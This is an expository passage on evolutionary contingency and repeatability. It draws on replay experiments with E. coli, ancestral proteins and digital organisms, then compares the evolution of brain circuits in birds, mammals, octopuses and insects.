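Some protein networks may be very large. *High fitness paths can connect proteins with low sequence overlap* describes computed paths between two related resistance enzymes that differ at 163 positions. Estimated fitness along these paths stayed between the values for the two enzymes, but the estimates come from a language model trained on proteins, and laboratory tests might reveal a drop in fitness. A drawback of large networks is that a population can wander in one for a very long time. If many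 genotypes produce a trait, it also tends to arise early and may spread before a rarer but fitter trait appears. The outcome then depends both on how often development produces each variant and on how fit each one is.

Selection can move a lineage off a peak if the environment changes so that a neighboring genotype becomes fitter. Suppose conditions in the first example change so that the first mutation becomes harmful. Populations at 110 lose it and move to 010, while those at 011 never had it and stay there. When the old conditions return, each population at 010 has a 70% chance of reaching 011. This episode raises the share at the best genotype from 23% to 0.23 + (0.77 × 0.7), or about 77%. Other changes could just as easily move a population away from the best genotype, so a variable environment makes lineages less stuck but doesn't guarantee that they improve.

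### From single genes to brains

Evidence from these landscapes only partly applies to brains. Bacterial populations are enormous and reproduce mostly without sex. Animals with large brains usually live in much smaller populations, so drift is stronger, but they also reproduce sexually, which breaks up rare combinations of genes. Thousands of genes influence a brain, so there are more ways around an obstacle but also more gene interactions that could create one. Resistance to one antibiotic is also a single, simple function, whereas a brain has to do many things at once.

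Unlike enzymes, bodies develop, and the little evidence on development gives less support to the idea that selection can reach any design. For a doctoral thesis, Srivastava studied Biomorphs, computer-drawn figures invented by Richard Dawkins that grow from a few "genes" by simple rules. When fitness depended on similarity to a target figure, uphill paths to the target were common, yet very few simulated populations reached it. On average, 68% of populations stopped at a local peak, and the other 32% were still wandering among equally fit forms after a million steps. Biomorphs are a toy model, and each mutation can change a gene by only one unit, which limits the available paths. But the result is a reason not to assume that bodies are as easy to improve as Papkou's enzyme.

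An architecture is also much coarser than a genotype. Any two crows differ at many places in their DNA but have the same kind of brain, so a lineage can keep evolving without changing its architecture. To change it, the lineage must pass through a series of working brains, each at least nearly as good as the one before. Nobody has measured such a series, but some are easy to imagine. A worm's nervous system could add looping connections one at a time, and if Barron and colleagues are right that loops save resources, each addition might save more resources than it uses. Turning a clustered pallium into a layered one looks harder, because the embryo would have to put many cells in new places and reconnect them, and a brain halfway between the two designs might work less well than either.

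If brains become entrenched as the laryngeal nerve has, their layout should be harder to change than their function. The nerve takes the same detour in bats and humans, but bats use it to make echolocation calls and humans use it to speak. Similarly, birds might be unable to evolve a layered cortex but still have evolved much of the computation that mammals perform with theirs.

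## Does evolution repeat itself when it is run again?

Biologists can test how often populations end up with different designs by letting the same organisms evolve many times and comparing the results. Laboratories have run small versions of Gould's experiment of replaying life's tape, which he thought nobody could perform. Most of these experiments have used bacteria or viruses, and a few have used reconstructed ancient proteins or self-copying computer programs.

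### How to run a replay

In a *parallel replay*, researchers start several populations from one ancestor and keep them in identical conditions. Any differences that appear between the populations must come from chance. This design can't show whether a different ancestor would have changed the outcome.

An *analytic replay* restarts evolution from stored samples. Many bacteria survive freezing, so researchers can freeze part of a population every few months, thaw it years later and let it evolve again. If a trait depends on an earlier change, it should evolve more often from samples taken after that change than from samples taken before it.

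In a *historical difference experiment*, researchers move populations that have already evolved apart into the same new conditions. If selection can override history, the populations should become more alike.

Blount, Lenski and Losos surveyed 51 studies of 17 species. Thirty-five of the studies used parallel replays, 14 used populations with different histories, and only 5 restarted evolution from earlier points (a few studies used more than one design). Replicate populations usually changed in the same general direction, but they were more alike in fitness than in other traits, and least alike in their genes. The researchers chose the studies for variety, so the survey can't be used to estimate what share of evolution is repeatable.

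### Separating adaptation, chance and history

Travisano, Mongold and colleagues (1995), in *Experimental Tests of the Roles of Adaptation, Chance, and History in Evolution*, measured these three influences in one experiment. They took one clone from each of twelve populations of *E. coli* that had lived on glucose for 2,000 generations, and founded three new populations from each clone. These 36 populations then evolved for 1,000 generations on a different sugar, maltose.

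The calculation is easiest to follow with two founders and invented numbers:

| Founder | Fitness at the start | Fitness of its three populations at the end | Average at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 1.20, 1.22, 1.24 | 1.22 |
| B | 1.10 | 1.23, 1.25, 1.27 | 1.25 |

Adaptation is the change in the overall average, here from 0.90 to about 1.24. Chance is the variation among populations with the same founder, which has a variance of 0.0004. History is the variation between founders. The variance between A and B was 0.08 at the start, and the variance between their averages at the end is 0.00045. Some of that is chance, because the averages of three populations would differ slightly even if the founders had been identical. Averaging three populations divides the chance variance by three, so history accounts for 0.00045 − 0.0004/3, or about 0.0003. In this example, selection erased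 nearly all of the founders' differences.

Travisano and colleagues found much the same pattern when they measured fitness in the real populations. The founders differed a lot in how well they grew on maltose, but their descendants soon had similar fitness. History and chance had a stronger influence on cell size than on fitness, probably because cell size was only weakly correlated with fitness. A founder that grows badly on maltose has a lot to gain from mutations that speed up its growth, so selection closes the gap. Selection does much less to remove an inherited difference that hardly affects growth.

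The same could be true of brains. Selection might bring two lineages to similar performance on an important task while leaving differences in how their brains do it, as long as neither way reduces fitness much more than the other.

Even fitness doesn't always converge. Blount, Lenski and Losos describe two closely related virus strains that differed in how far they could improve, because earlier evolution had left them in different parts of the fitness landscape. They conclude that selection is less able to make populations alike the longer those populations have been apart and the more their past environments differed.

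### One population in twelve

The twelve glucose populations belong to the longest-running replay, which Richard Lenski began in 1988 with a single strain of *E. coli*. Every day, researchers move 1% of each population to fresh broth, where it grows a hundredfold over about 6.6 generations. Every 500 generations, they freeze a sample.

The populations have mostly evolved in parallel. According to *What is adaptation by natural selection?* (2017), a typical population became about 70% fitter over 50,000 generations, while a typical pair differed in fitness by only a few percent. *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population* (Blount, 2011) adds that all twelve evolved larger cells and lost the ability to live on the sugar ribose, and that at least three genes changed in every population.

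The broth also contains citrate, at about twelve times the concentration of the glucose, to help the bacteria take up iron. *E. coli* normally can't feed on citrate when oxygen is present, because it doesn't make the protein that carries citrate into the cell. In January 2003, after more than 33,000 generations, a postdoctoral researcher named Tim Cooper noticed that one of the twelve flasks was much cloudier than the rest. Its bacteria had evolved the ability to use citrate.

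The population may simply have been lucky to get a very rare mutation that could have occurred in any of the twelve at any time. Or earlier mutations, which had accumulated for unrelated reasons, may have made the ability easier to evolve.

Zachary Blount tested these explanations by restarting the population from frozen samples, work he describes in American Scientist (2017). The experiments took almost three years and more than 40 trillion cells. Of 270 clones from different times in the population's history, 13 produced citrate users, 17 times in total. All 13 came from generation 20,000 or later. Blount found no citrate users among 8.4 trillion cells of the original ancestor. If the ancestor's mutation rate had been as high as 3.6 per 10 trillion cells, he would have had a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

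These results favour the second explanation. But the ability remained extremely rare even in restarts from late samples, so the earlier mutations made it possible but still unlikely. This fits Beatty's combined sense of contingency.

### What the earlier mutations did

Blount, Barrick and colleagues (2012), in *Genomic analysis of a key innovation in an experimental Escherichia coli population*, sequenced 29 clones to reconstruct how the trait evolved. They divide its evolution into potentiation, when earlier mutations make the trait accessible; actualization, when it first appears; and refinement, when it becomes useful.

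The actualizing mutation duplicated a stretch of DNA containing *citT*, the gene for a citrate transporter, and put one copy of the gene next to a genetic switch that is active when oxygen is present. When Blount and colleagues built this arrangement into a potentiated clone, the bacteria didn't start growing on citrate until more than 60 hours after the glucose ran out, and their competitive advantage was only 1%. Selection could then improve citrate use step by step. Later bacteria carried more copies of the arrangement and grew much better.

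Potentiation is harder to study because it produces no obvious trait of its own. Three lineages had coexisted in the flask for more than 10,000 generations, and the citrate users came from one of them. In the restarts, 8 of 37 clones from that lineage evolved citrate use, compared with 4 of 152 from the other two. Blount and colleagues inserted many copies of the new arrangement into bacteria from all three lineages and the ancestor. Only the clone from the successful lineage grew quickly and consistently on citrate, which is strong evidence of epistasis.

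Acetate, the acid in vinegar, is part of the explanation. An early mutation made the bacteria consume glucose faster but leak acetate, and later mutations helped some of them feed on it. Cells process acetate and citrate through the same Krebs cycle, so becoming better at using acetate prepared the bacteria to use citrate. *Fine-tuning citrate synthase flux potentiates and refines metabolic innovation* (2015) traces a mutation affecting one enzyme in this cycle. The mutation arose before citrate use did and is present in every citrate user. Other populations had one or two of the three adaptations to acetate, but American Scientist reports that none had them all. Without the third, using citrate would have harmed the cell.

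Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, found that citrate use would also have been slightly beneficial to the original ancestor. But early in the experiment, other mutations improved growth on glucose so much that bacteria carrying them would have outcompeted a rare citrate user. Citrate use then became harmful in the bacteria that had adapted to glucose, until later mutations made it slightly beneficial again, after competition had eased. So whether citrate use evolved depended on when the mutation for it arose, as well as on which other mutations were present.

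In the same flask, bacteria that couldn't use citrate survived alongside the citrate users for more than 10,000 generations and then disappeared. *Replaying Evolution to Test the Cause of Extinction of One Ecotype* (2015) tested whether this extinction was inevitable by restarting evolution from two earlier samples, with 20 populations from each. If the citrate users had become too competitive, the other bacteria should have died out again in restarts from shortly before the extinction. They survived in all 40 populations. An accidental disturbance in the laboratory probably caused the extinction, which makes it a small example of the kind of loss Gould had in mind.

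### Was citrate use really so rare?

In 2016 another laboratory reported 46 citrate-using mutants of *E. coli*, which evolved in as few as 12 generations. The researchers concluded that the trait had seemed rare only because of the conditions in Lenski's experiment, and that no new genetic information had evolved. In *Similar Data, Different Conclusions*, Taylor describes the resulting debate as more about semantics than science.

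The two sides largely agree on the data. The new mutants had the same kinds of changes affecting *citT* as Lenski's bacteria, but they arose when citrate was the main food available and the bacteria had a long time to start using it. Blount, Lenski and Losos call this prolonged, intense and focused selection. In Lenski's experiment, researchers move the bacteria to fresh broth every 24 hours. The earliest form of the trait needed more than 60 hours to have much effect, so a mutant that would have done well in a flask left for weeks had almost no chance to benefit.

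The critics are therefore right that citrate use is not especially difficult for *E. coli* to evolve. But the restarts still showed that history made a difference, because they compared early and late bacteria under the same conditions. On Wong's account of contingency, we have to specify which replays we mean. Citrate use was highly contingent under a daily supply of glucose and much less so when selection favoured it directly. An ability that looks like a fluke in one environment may evolve readily in another, and the same could be true of mental abilities.

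### Replaying the evolution of ancient proteins

Joseph Thornton's laboratory has studied contingency over much longer periods. Researchers compare related proteins in living species, infer the sequences of the ancestral proteins, and make and test those proteins.

One case is the glucocorticoid receptor, a protein that lets vertebrate cells respond to the stress hormone cortisol. An ancestor from about 440 million years ago responded to several hormones, but by 420 million years ago its descendant responded only to cortisol. According to American Scientist, researchers identified five mutations that had changed the receptor's sensitivity. When they put those five into the older protein, it stopped responding to any hormone. It worked only if they also added two "permissive" mutations, which resemble the potentiating mutations in the citrate case. These two had no effect on cortisol sensitivity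 by themselves, so selection couldn't have favoured them for that effect.

This shows that the actual route depended on earlier accidents, but it doesn't show whether alternatives existed. Starr, Picton and Thornton (2017), in *Alternative evolutionary histories in the sequence space of an ancient protein*, looked for other routes in a related receptor whose ancestor had switched from binding one DNA sequence to another. They varied four positions in the part of the protein that touches the DNA. With 20 possible amino acids at each position, this gave 20^4 = 160,000 versions.

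Hundreds of these versions performed the new function at least as well as the one that evolved, through various biochemical mechanisms. All of them needed permissive mutations first, though not always the ones that occurred historically. Evolution would probably have reached a different solution if it had started from a different version of the ancestor that performed the old function just as well. So the version that evolved was neither the only one available nor clearly the best. This is some of the clearest evidence for the contingency thesis's claim that several designs are viable, but it comes from a few positions in a protein and may not apply to brains.

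Xie, Pu and colleagues (2021), in *Contingency and chance erase necessity in the experimental evolution of ancestral proteins*, reran evolution from several points in the history of the BCL-2 protein family. These proteins help control when cells die, partly by binding to other proteins. Some bind to both BID and NOXA, and others only to BID. The researchers started with six proteins, four reconstructed ancestors and two modern human ones. They put three under selection to lose NOXA binding and three under selection to gain it, with four replicates of each.

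The researchers put each protein's gene into a virus that infects bacteria and arranged for the virus to multiply only if the protein had the binding function they were selecting for. After four days, or about 100 rounds of viral replication, all 24 populations had evolved this function. But of the 100 mutations that became reasonably common, 73 did so in only one population, and just four appeared in more than one replicate and from more than one starting protein. On average, two populations differed in 78% of their mutations if they had the same starting protein and in 92% if they had different ones.

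Xie and colleagues measured variation as the probability that two randomly chosen proteins differ at a given position. On average, chance made this probability 30% higher between replicates than within one replicate, and history made it another 80% higher between starting proteins. The two effects multiply, so together they made variation about 2.4 times as high. The effect of history grew with the evolutionary distance between the starting proteins, while the effect of chance stayed about the same. Between the two human proteins, whose common ancestor lived near the origin of animals, history had about three times the effect of chance.

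The cause was epistasis. In 11 of 12 tests, mutations that produced the required binding in one starting protein failed to do so in another. Much of the effect of chance arose because several sets of mutations could do the same job in a given protein.

History sometimes affected function as well. Xie and colleagues selected for proteins that would bind to NOXA but not BID, which no known member of the family does. The human protein MCL-1 evolved this ability readily. Two evolved versions of human BCL-2, which already bound to the same two partners as MCL-1, failed to do so, and their populations died out. Proteins with the same function therefore differed in what they could evolve next. If brains are similar, two species that produce the same abilities in different ways could differ in which new abilities they could evolve.

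### Replaying the origin of learning

No laboratory can rerun the evolution of an animal brain, but researchers have rerun the evolution of learning in *digital organisms*, which are computer programs that copy themselves with occasional mutations and compete to reproduce. Researchers set up the programs' environment and can record their full ancestry.

Pontes, Mobley and colleagues (2020), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Associative Learning*, started with programs that could neither move nor learn. The programs evolved in four environments with trails of nutrients and cues that could indicate which way to go. When a cue had the same meaning in every generation, a fixed reflex was enough to follow the trail. Learning became useful when a cue's meaning varied between generations but stayed the same for part of a program's life. A program could then find out what the cue meant and use it further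 along the trail.

Behaviour evolved in a fairly predictable order. Simple reflexes came before learning and provided parts for it. Barron and colleagues similarly claim that some cognitive changes are possible only after others. But learning was only one of several successful behaviours, so it wasn't guaranteed to evolve even in an environment that rewarded it.

Ferguson and Ofria (2023), in *Potentiating Mutations Facilitate the Evolution of Associative Learning in Digital Organisms*, used the same method as the citrate restarts. They took populations that had evolved learning, went back to earlier points in their ancestry, and reran evolution many times from each. Particular mutations made learning much more likely to evolve in later runs. So the evolution of learning, like that of citrate use, can depend on earlier chance mutations.

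There is also some evidence that history makes digital evolution *more* repeatable. In his dissertation, Blount cites work by Gabriel Yedid and Graham Bell, who found that digital organisms with no history evolved into many different well-adapted forms, even in a very simple environment. Organisms with more history evolved into a narrower range of forms. If this is common, it is another reason to treat repetition among lineages with shared ancestry as weak evidence of good design.

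Programs like these are much simpler than animals, and their designers choose which instructions the programs can use and which tasks they face. The experiments are good evidence that the evolution of learning can depend on both the environment and earlier mutations. They are weaker evidence about how often this happened in animals, or whether animals that evolved learning separately would learn by the same procedure.

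### Repeatable at what level?

The table compares the results of three experiments at the levels of function, gene and mutation:

| Experiment | Function | Gene | Mutation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve populations living on glucose | All became much fitter, to a similar degree | Many of the same genes changed, including at least three in every population | The exact change was rarely the same |
| Restarts of the citrate population | 13 of 270 clones evolved citrate use | All 19 new citrate users examined had changes affecting *citT* | No two of the eight similar duplications had the same boundaries, and other mutants had different kinds of change |
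| BCL-2 proteins | All 24 populations evolved the required binding | The same in every run, because only one gene could evolve | 73 of 100 mutations became common in only one population |

Function is usually the most repeatable level, partly because the experiment selects for it. The citrate restarts are an exception, because citrate use rarely evolved again but always involved the same gene when it did. The bacteria had only one suitable transporter readily available, and there were many ways to switch it on.

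Later, smaller experiments show similar differences between levels. *Genotypic but not phenotypic historical contingency revealed by viral experimental evolution* (2013) reports that the viruses' history affected their genes but not their traits. *Phenotypic and Genotypic Adaptation of Escherichia coli to Thermal Stress* (2023) found that history could affect both, because how bacteria adapted to heat depended on their genetic background. *Historical contingency limits adaptive diversification in a spatially structured environment* (Patton, Meraz and colleagues, 2025) reports that history can also restrict how much a population diversifies.

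Contingency and repetition can occur together, even at the level of individual mutations. *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion is characterized by extreme parallelism* (2024) reports that starving bacteria often evolved the same mutations, and that many of these were beneficial only after certain others had occurred. If nearly every population acquires the same early mutation, the mutations that depend on it will tend to recur as well.

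A cognitive architecture doesn't correspond to any one of these levels. It is much coarser than a genotype, so the variety of mutations in these experiments is weak evidence that replays would produce different architectures. Repeated function is also weak evidence that replays would produce the same architecture. Starr and colleagues come closest to a useful comparison because they examined how the proteins they studied worked and found different mechanisms behind the same function.

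The experiments probably also make evolution look more repeatable than it is between distant lineages, because most start with identical or closely related organisms. Blount, Lenski and Losos report that close relatives in nature also adapt in similar ways more often than distant ones. For example, lizards that researchers moved to places with narrow perches repeatedly evolved shorter legs. Separate populations of one species often already carry the same genetic variants, which makes such repetition easier.

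Woodpeckers and the aye-aye, a lemur from Madagascar, had much less in common to begin with. Both find and dig out grubs inside dead wood, the woodpecker with a hammering beak and a long tongue, and the aye-aye with chisel-like teeth and a long, thin finger. Their tools differ because birds had no teeth or fingers to adapt and primates had no beak.

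## Brains that evolved separately: what is shared and what is different

Lineages that evolved complex brains after they split come close to a natural replay of evolution, although they inherited some of the same parts.

### Birds and mammals

The last common ancestor of birds and mammals was a lizard-like animal that lived about 320 million years ago. It already had a pallium, including some form of hippocampus, so both lineages inherited a forebrain. Researchers disagree about whether they also inherited the circuits in the pallium that process what the animal sees, hears and feels, or evolved them separately.

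In mammals these circuits are in the neocortex and have three main kinds of neuron. Input neurons receive signals from the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain. Integrators combine the signals, and output neurons send the results to other parts of the brain. Birds have two sets of neurons that fill the same three roles. One is in the dorsal ventricular ridge, or DVR, a large mass of neurons that makes up most of the bird pallium. The other is in the hyperpallium, at the top of the brain.

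| Role | Mammalian neocortex | Bird DVR (visual pathway) | Bird hyperpallium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Layer 4 | Entopallium | Intercalated part |
| Integration | Layers 2 and 3 | Dorsal nidopallium and mesopallium | Intermediate and densocellular parts |
| Output | Layers 5 and 6 | Arcopallium | Apical part |

The neuroanatomist Harvey Karten mapped circuits in the DVR in the 1960s and concluded that birds and mammals had inherited them from their common ancestor. According to Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals*, Luis Puelles later compared embryos and concluded that the circuits had evolved separately. The neocortex grows from the upper part of the embryo's pallium, while most of the DVR grows from the lower part, which in mammals mostly produces the amygdala and the cortex for smell.

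In *A cortex-like canonical circuit in the avian forebrain* (2020), Martin Stacho and colleagues strengthened the evidence that birds and mammals have similar brain wiring. They mapped nerve fibres in three dimensions by shining polarised light through thin slices of pigeon and owl brains, since fibres alter the light according to their direction. They also injected tracers to see which cells were connected. In the sensory parts of the pallium, the fibres ran in two directions at right angles and formed layers and columns, with the same small circuit repeated many times, much as in the neocortex.

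Not all of the pallium has this layout. Maldarelli and Güntürkün (2025), in *Conscious birds*, point out that the nidopallium caudolaterale (NCL), which performs many of the functions of the mammalian prefrontal cortex, has no layers. They suggest that layers suit sensory areas because signals from the eye arrive as a map. If each point on the map needs several kinds of analysis, such as for edges, brightness and colour, a brain can stack one sheet of neurons for each kind. A region that handles memory or decisions may benefit less from layers.

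Hahn and colleagues recorded working-memory activity in the NCL, which lacks the layers of cortex, so the match they found with monkeys is good evidence that at least one algorithm doesn't depend on layers.

The connections between regions are also similar in birds and mammals. The NCL and the prefrontal cortex are both hubs that exchange signals with many specialised areas. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive approach to characterize the circuit between the E and the MVL*, traced the fibres between two visual areas of the pigeon's pallium. Signals can travel both ways, as they do between mammals' visual areas, but the pigeon's forward connection is stronger than its backward one.

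### Three studies of how the circuits are built

In February 2025 *Science* published three studies of the cells in these circuits. Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues (2025), in *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*, studied when and where the neurons form. They injected different embryos at different stages with a chemical that dividing cells build into their DNA, which marks the neurons that form at about that time. They later examined the brains to work out the order in which each circuit develops.

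In the mouse neocortex, the output neurons form first, then the input neurons and finally the integrators. In the visual part of the chick's DVR, the input neurons form first, and the last neurons to form don't join the circuit. In the hyperpallium, a neuron's role has no clear relation to when it forms. The gecko's DVR seems to develop like the chick's, while its dorsal cortex, a simpler layered region, seems to develop more like the mouse's neocortex. The gecko results come from only eight embryos.

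A single stem cell in a mouse embryo can produce every kind of neuron in the cortical circuit, but a chick embryo needs at least two stem cells in different places to produce every kind in the DVR circuit.

Differences in when neurons form are, on their own, weak evidence of separate ancestry. In the chick's dorsal ventricular ridge (DVR), most neurons in Field L, a hearing area, form late, while those in the main visual input area form early. If timing varies this much within one bird, it could also have changed in a circuit that birds and mammals both inherited.

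Rueda-Alaña and colleagues also compared which genes were active in 3,123 chick neurons and 3,634 mouse neurons that had formed early in development. They grouped the cells by gene activity, without regard to species. Four of the six groups of excitatory neurons, which make other neurons more active, consisted almost entirely of cells from one species. None of the four groups of inhibitory neurons, which make other neurons less active, was made up almost entirely of one species.

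Zaremba, Fallahshahroudi and colleagues (2024), in *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds*, catalogued many more cells, about 92,000 from the pallium of adult chickens and 142,000 from embryos at eight stages. They compared these with cells from mice and lizards. Nearly all the chicken's inhibitory neurons had clear counterparts in mice, as did many of the excitatory neurons in the hippocampus. Most other excitatory neurons had changed a great deal.

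Even where Zaremba and colleagues matched a type of chicken neuron to one in the mouse, the two often had different roles. Input neurons in the chicken's nidopallium most resembled cells in the mouse's smell cortex, not the input neurons in layer 4 of the neocortex. Many neurons in the mesopallium resembled cells from the deepest layers of the neocortex, but some of those deep cells send signals to the thalamus, while mesopallial neurons mostly send signals to other parts of the forebrain. Zaremba told Quanta Magazine that the same circuits can be built from different cell types.

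The third study, *Enhancer-driven cell type comparison reveals similarities between the mammalian and bird pallium* (Hecker, Kempynck and colleagues, 2025), compared enhancers, which are stretches of DNA that help to switch genes on in particular cells. Different cell types rely on different combinations of short DNA patterns in their enhancers. The researchers trained separate neural networks for chickens, mice and humans to recognise a cell type from these patterns, then tested each network on DNA from another species.

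The mouse and human networks correctly classified chicken DNA from inhibitory neurons and from cells that aren't neurons. The chicken's excitatory neurons had no one-to-one matches. Some from the nidopallium and hyperpallium were most like neurons in the neocortex's upper layers and the smell cortex, while some from the mesopallium were most like neurons in the neocortex's deep layers.

Hecker and colleagues tested two of these matches by attaching chicken enhancers to a gene for a fluorescent protein and putting them into mice. An enhancer from the nidopallium and hyperpallium was active in the upper layers and the smell cortex, as predicted. One from the mesopallium was faintly active in the deep layers. It was more active in the hippocampus and thalamus, possibly because of the virus that carried it.

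### Inherited or evolved twice?

All three groups agree that birds and mammals inherited most of their types of inhibitory neuron, but they disagree about the rest of the circuit. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues conclude that the sensory circuits probably evolved separately and converged. Hecker and colleagues think the common ancestor already had neurons with enhancer patterns like those of the neocortex, and that each lineage then modified or repurposed them. This fits neither Karten's account nor Puelles's.

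Zaremba and colleagues consider some excitatory cells inherited, such as those of the claustrum (a thin sheet of neurons beneath the cortex), but find no clear counterpart for others. They reported a "homology" between the mesopallium and the deep cortical layers in their 2024 preprint, but called the two merely "akin" in the abstract of the *Science* version.

The case for separate evolution assumes that if animals inherited a circuit from a common ancestor, their embryos should also build it in the way they inherited. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues support this assumption with the cerebellum, where neurons form in the same order across several amniotes. They add that no one has found the three-role circuit in amphibians. But they accept that they can't rule out that the ancestor had the circuit and selection preserved it because it was useful, while the way embryos build it changed.

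The embryologist Gavin de Beer pointed out in 1971 that the gut forms from different parts of the embryo in sharks, frogs and birds, although vertebrates clearly inherited the gut from a common ancestor. So a difference in how an organ develops in two animals is evidence against common inheritance, but doesn't rule it out.

Adult neurons can also resemble each other without sharing an origin. In chicken embryos, neurons of the hyperpallium and nidopallium come from separate sources and differ in the genes they use, but by adulthood some are almost indistinguishable. Zaremba and colleagues found 3,932 stretches of DNA whose accessibility differed among kinds of excitatory neuron, but none that differed between matching neurons from the two regions. They suspect that the increase in sensory input after hatching completes the change. If doing the same job can make unrelated cells this similar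 within one brain, it could also do so between species, so some matches between chickens and mice may not reflect shared ancestry.

The groups also disagree about intermediate progenitors, cells that divide again before becoming neurons and help make the mammalian cortex large. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues found no clear equivalent in chicks. Zaremba and colleagues did, although these cells seem to multiply less than in mammals. This may be partly because Zaremba's group examined later stages of development.

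Experts who have read the papers still disagree about whether Puelles or Karten was right. Quanta Magazine reports that the neurobiologist Maria Tosches favours Puelles, while Güntürkün thinks the results fit Karten's ideas better. Fernando García-Moreno, who led the work on timing, said, "Both of them were right; none of them was wrong." *Divergent structural trajectories for pallial regionalization within reptiles reveal conserved evolutionary blueprints* (2026) still describes the number of basic divisions in the pallium, and how they correspond between species, as subjects of long-standing debate.

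Birds and mammals seem to have inherited a pallium, a thalamus that sends signals to it, inhibitory neurons and at least some kinds of excitatory neuron from their common ancestor, but they probably assembled much of the three-role circuit separately. *Evolutionarily informed gene sets reveal conserved and lineage-modified transcriptional programs* (2026) reports that kinds of cell can stay the same in vertebrate brains while their arrangement changes, which supports part of this account. The shared circuit is therefore some evidence for the role of good design, but it is weaker evidence because both lineages started with many of the same parts.

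### The octopus's vertical lobe and arms

The lineages of octopuses and vertebrates separated between about 582 and 558 million years ago. Their last common ancestor was probably a small sea animal with nerve cells, synapses (the junctions where one nerve cell signals to another) and cells that could detect light. Biologists disagree about whether it had a brain.

The developing nerve cord of the bristleworm *Platynereis* has a pattern of gene activity much like that of the vertebrate spinal cord, which is evidence that the last common ancestor of octopuses and vertebrates had a nerve cord. But in 2018 José Martín-Durán and colleagues examined several less-studied groups of animals, found that this pattern was often missing, and concluded that nerve cords had evolved more than once. Either way, the ancestor had nothing like an octopus's brain, since most molluscs have much simpler brains.

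The vertical lobe, at the top of the octopus brain, helps the animal form long-term memories. When researchers remove it, octopuses have difficulty forming new memories. The lobe has three stages, in which incoming fibres connect to a far larger number of small cells, and these connect to a much smaller number of output neurons. Neuroscientists call this a fan-out, fan-in design.

Bidel, Meirovitch and colleagues (2023), in *Connectomics of the Octopus vulgaris vertical lobe*, traced the connections in a small block of the lobe using electron microscope images of very thin slices. From this sample, they estimated that about 1.8 million fibres carry signals into the whole lobe, where about 22 million small cells, called simple amacrine cells, receive them. Each of these cells takes its input from a single fibre, so an average fibre supplies about 12 of them.

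The vertical lobe also has about 400,000 complex amacrine cells, which combine many inputs. According to *Cellular and synaptic organization of the Octopus vertical lobe* (Bidel, Meirovitch and colleagues, 2025), these cells inhibit the output neurons, balancing the excitation from the simple cells.

Connections in the lobe grow stronger with use, as they do in the mammalian hippocampus. *Cephalopod Behavior* (2022) describes the way learning changes cells as closely similar to that in mammals, but the wiring around those cells as radically different. Octopuses and cuttlefish are close relatives and use the same overall design to learn, but they store the change at different stages. In 2011 Tal Shomrat and colleagues found that the connections that strengthen in octopuses are the ones that bring signals to the small cells, while in cuttlefish they are the ones that carry signals from them.

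The rest of the octopus's nervous system is even less like a vertebrate's, with about two-thirds of its neurons in the arms. Each arm has its own nerve cord, which can control many movements without detailed instructions from the brain. Yet some of these movements resemble those of a human arm. Germán Sumbre and colleagues reported in 2005 that an octopus bringing food to its mouth stiffens its arm into segments, with temporary joints like a shoulder, an elbow and a wrist. Because the arm has no fixed elbow, one forms where two waves of muscle activity meet, one starting at the food and the other at the base of the arm.

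Octopus arms aren't fully independent of the central brain, because octopuses can learn to guide an arm through a maze by sight. Vertebrates also leave some control to local circuits. A cat with a severed spinal cord can still make stepping movements on a treadmill. So the difference between octopuses and vertebrates is partly one of degree, although no vertebrate has such a large share of its neurons in its limbs.

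### Mushroom bodies and the cerebellum

Insects last shared an ancestor with vertebrates at about the same time as octopuses did, so the same doubts about that ancestor's brain apply. Insects use a pair of structures called the mushroom bodies to learn which smells signal food or danger. These structures also have a fan-out, fan-in design.

In a fruit fly, about 50 smell channels send signals to about 2,000 small neurons, called Kenyon cells, on each side of the brain. The Kenyon cells connect to a few dozen output neurons. A typical Kenyon cell receives about six inputs and responds only if several are active together. There are almost 16 million ways to choose six channels from 50, so different Kenyon cells can respond to different combinations.

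Only about one in 20 of a fly's Kenyon cells responds strongly to a given smell. If two smells each activate a random 5% of 2,000 cells, or 100 cells each, they share an average of 2,000 × 0.05² = 5 cells, so what the fly learns about one smell hardly affects its response to the other. If each smell activated half the cells, they would share an average of 500 out of 1,000, and the fly would confuse them more easily. Real smells don't activate cells completely at random, but an experiment that Andrew Lin and colleagues reported in 2014 supports the idea. When they blocked the large inhibitory neuron that keeps most Kenyon cells quiet, flies could still learn to tell very different smells apart but had trouble with similar ones.

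The cerebellum of vertebrates has much the same design as the mushroom body. Incoming fibres spread signals to a huge number of tiny granule cells, which receive about four inputs each. Each output neuron, called a Purkinje cell, collects signals from a great many granule cells. When a movement goes wrong, a separate fibre signals the error and weakens the connections that were active just before. In the mushroom body, neurons that release dopamine signal reward or punishment and weaken recently active connections in a similar way.

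The match is therefore quite close in both circuit and algorithm, and inheritance can't easily explain it, because vertebrates evolved the cerebellum only after their lineage had separated from that of insects. But the cerebellum mostly adjusts movements, while the mushroom body attaches a value to smells and other signals. Recordings from mice and zebrafish have also often found many more granule cells active at once than the few theorists expected.

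The octopus's vertical lobe fits this comparison less well than its shape suggests. *Cellular and synaptic organization of the Octopus vertical lobe* groups it with the mushroom body and the cerebellum, but each of its simple amacrine cells has only one input, so it can't detect combinations of inputs as a Kenyon cell does. The octopus might combine signals before they reach the lobe, or at a later stage. No one has recorded enough of these cells in a learning octopus to know how many are active at once, so the evidence for sparse activity comes from the wiring.

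### Do mushroom bodies and the pallium share an origin?

Some biologists think that insects' mushroom bodies and the vertebrate pallium descend from one structure in their common ancestor. Raju Tomer and colleagues made the best-known case for this in 2010, using *Platynereis*, which also has mushroom bodies. They combined images from many larvae into an average map of which genes were active in each cell. The mushroom bodies formed in a region with a combination of active genes much like that of the developing pallium. The researchers concluded that the common ancestor already had a small centre for processing smells and other chemical signals, which evolved into both structures.

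Some further support comes from octopuses. *Cell type diversity in a developing octopus brain* (2022) compared gene activity and matched cells of the vertical lobe with a type of Kenyon cell in flies. If all these learning centres descend from one, they are not three separate inventions.

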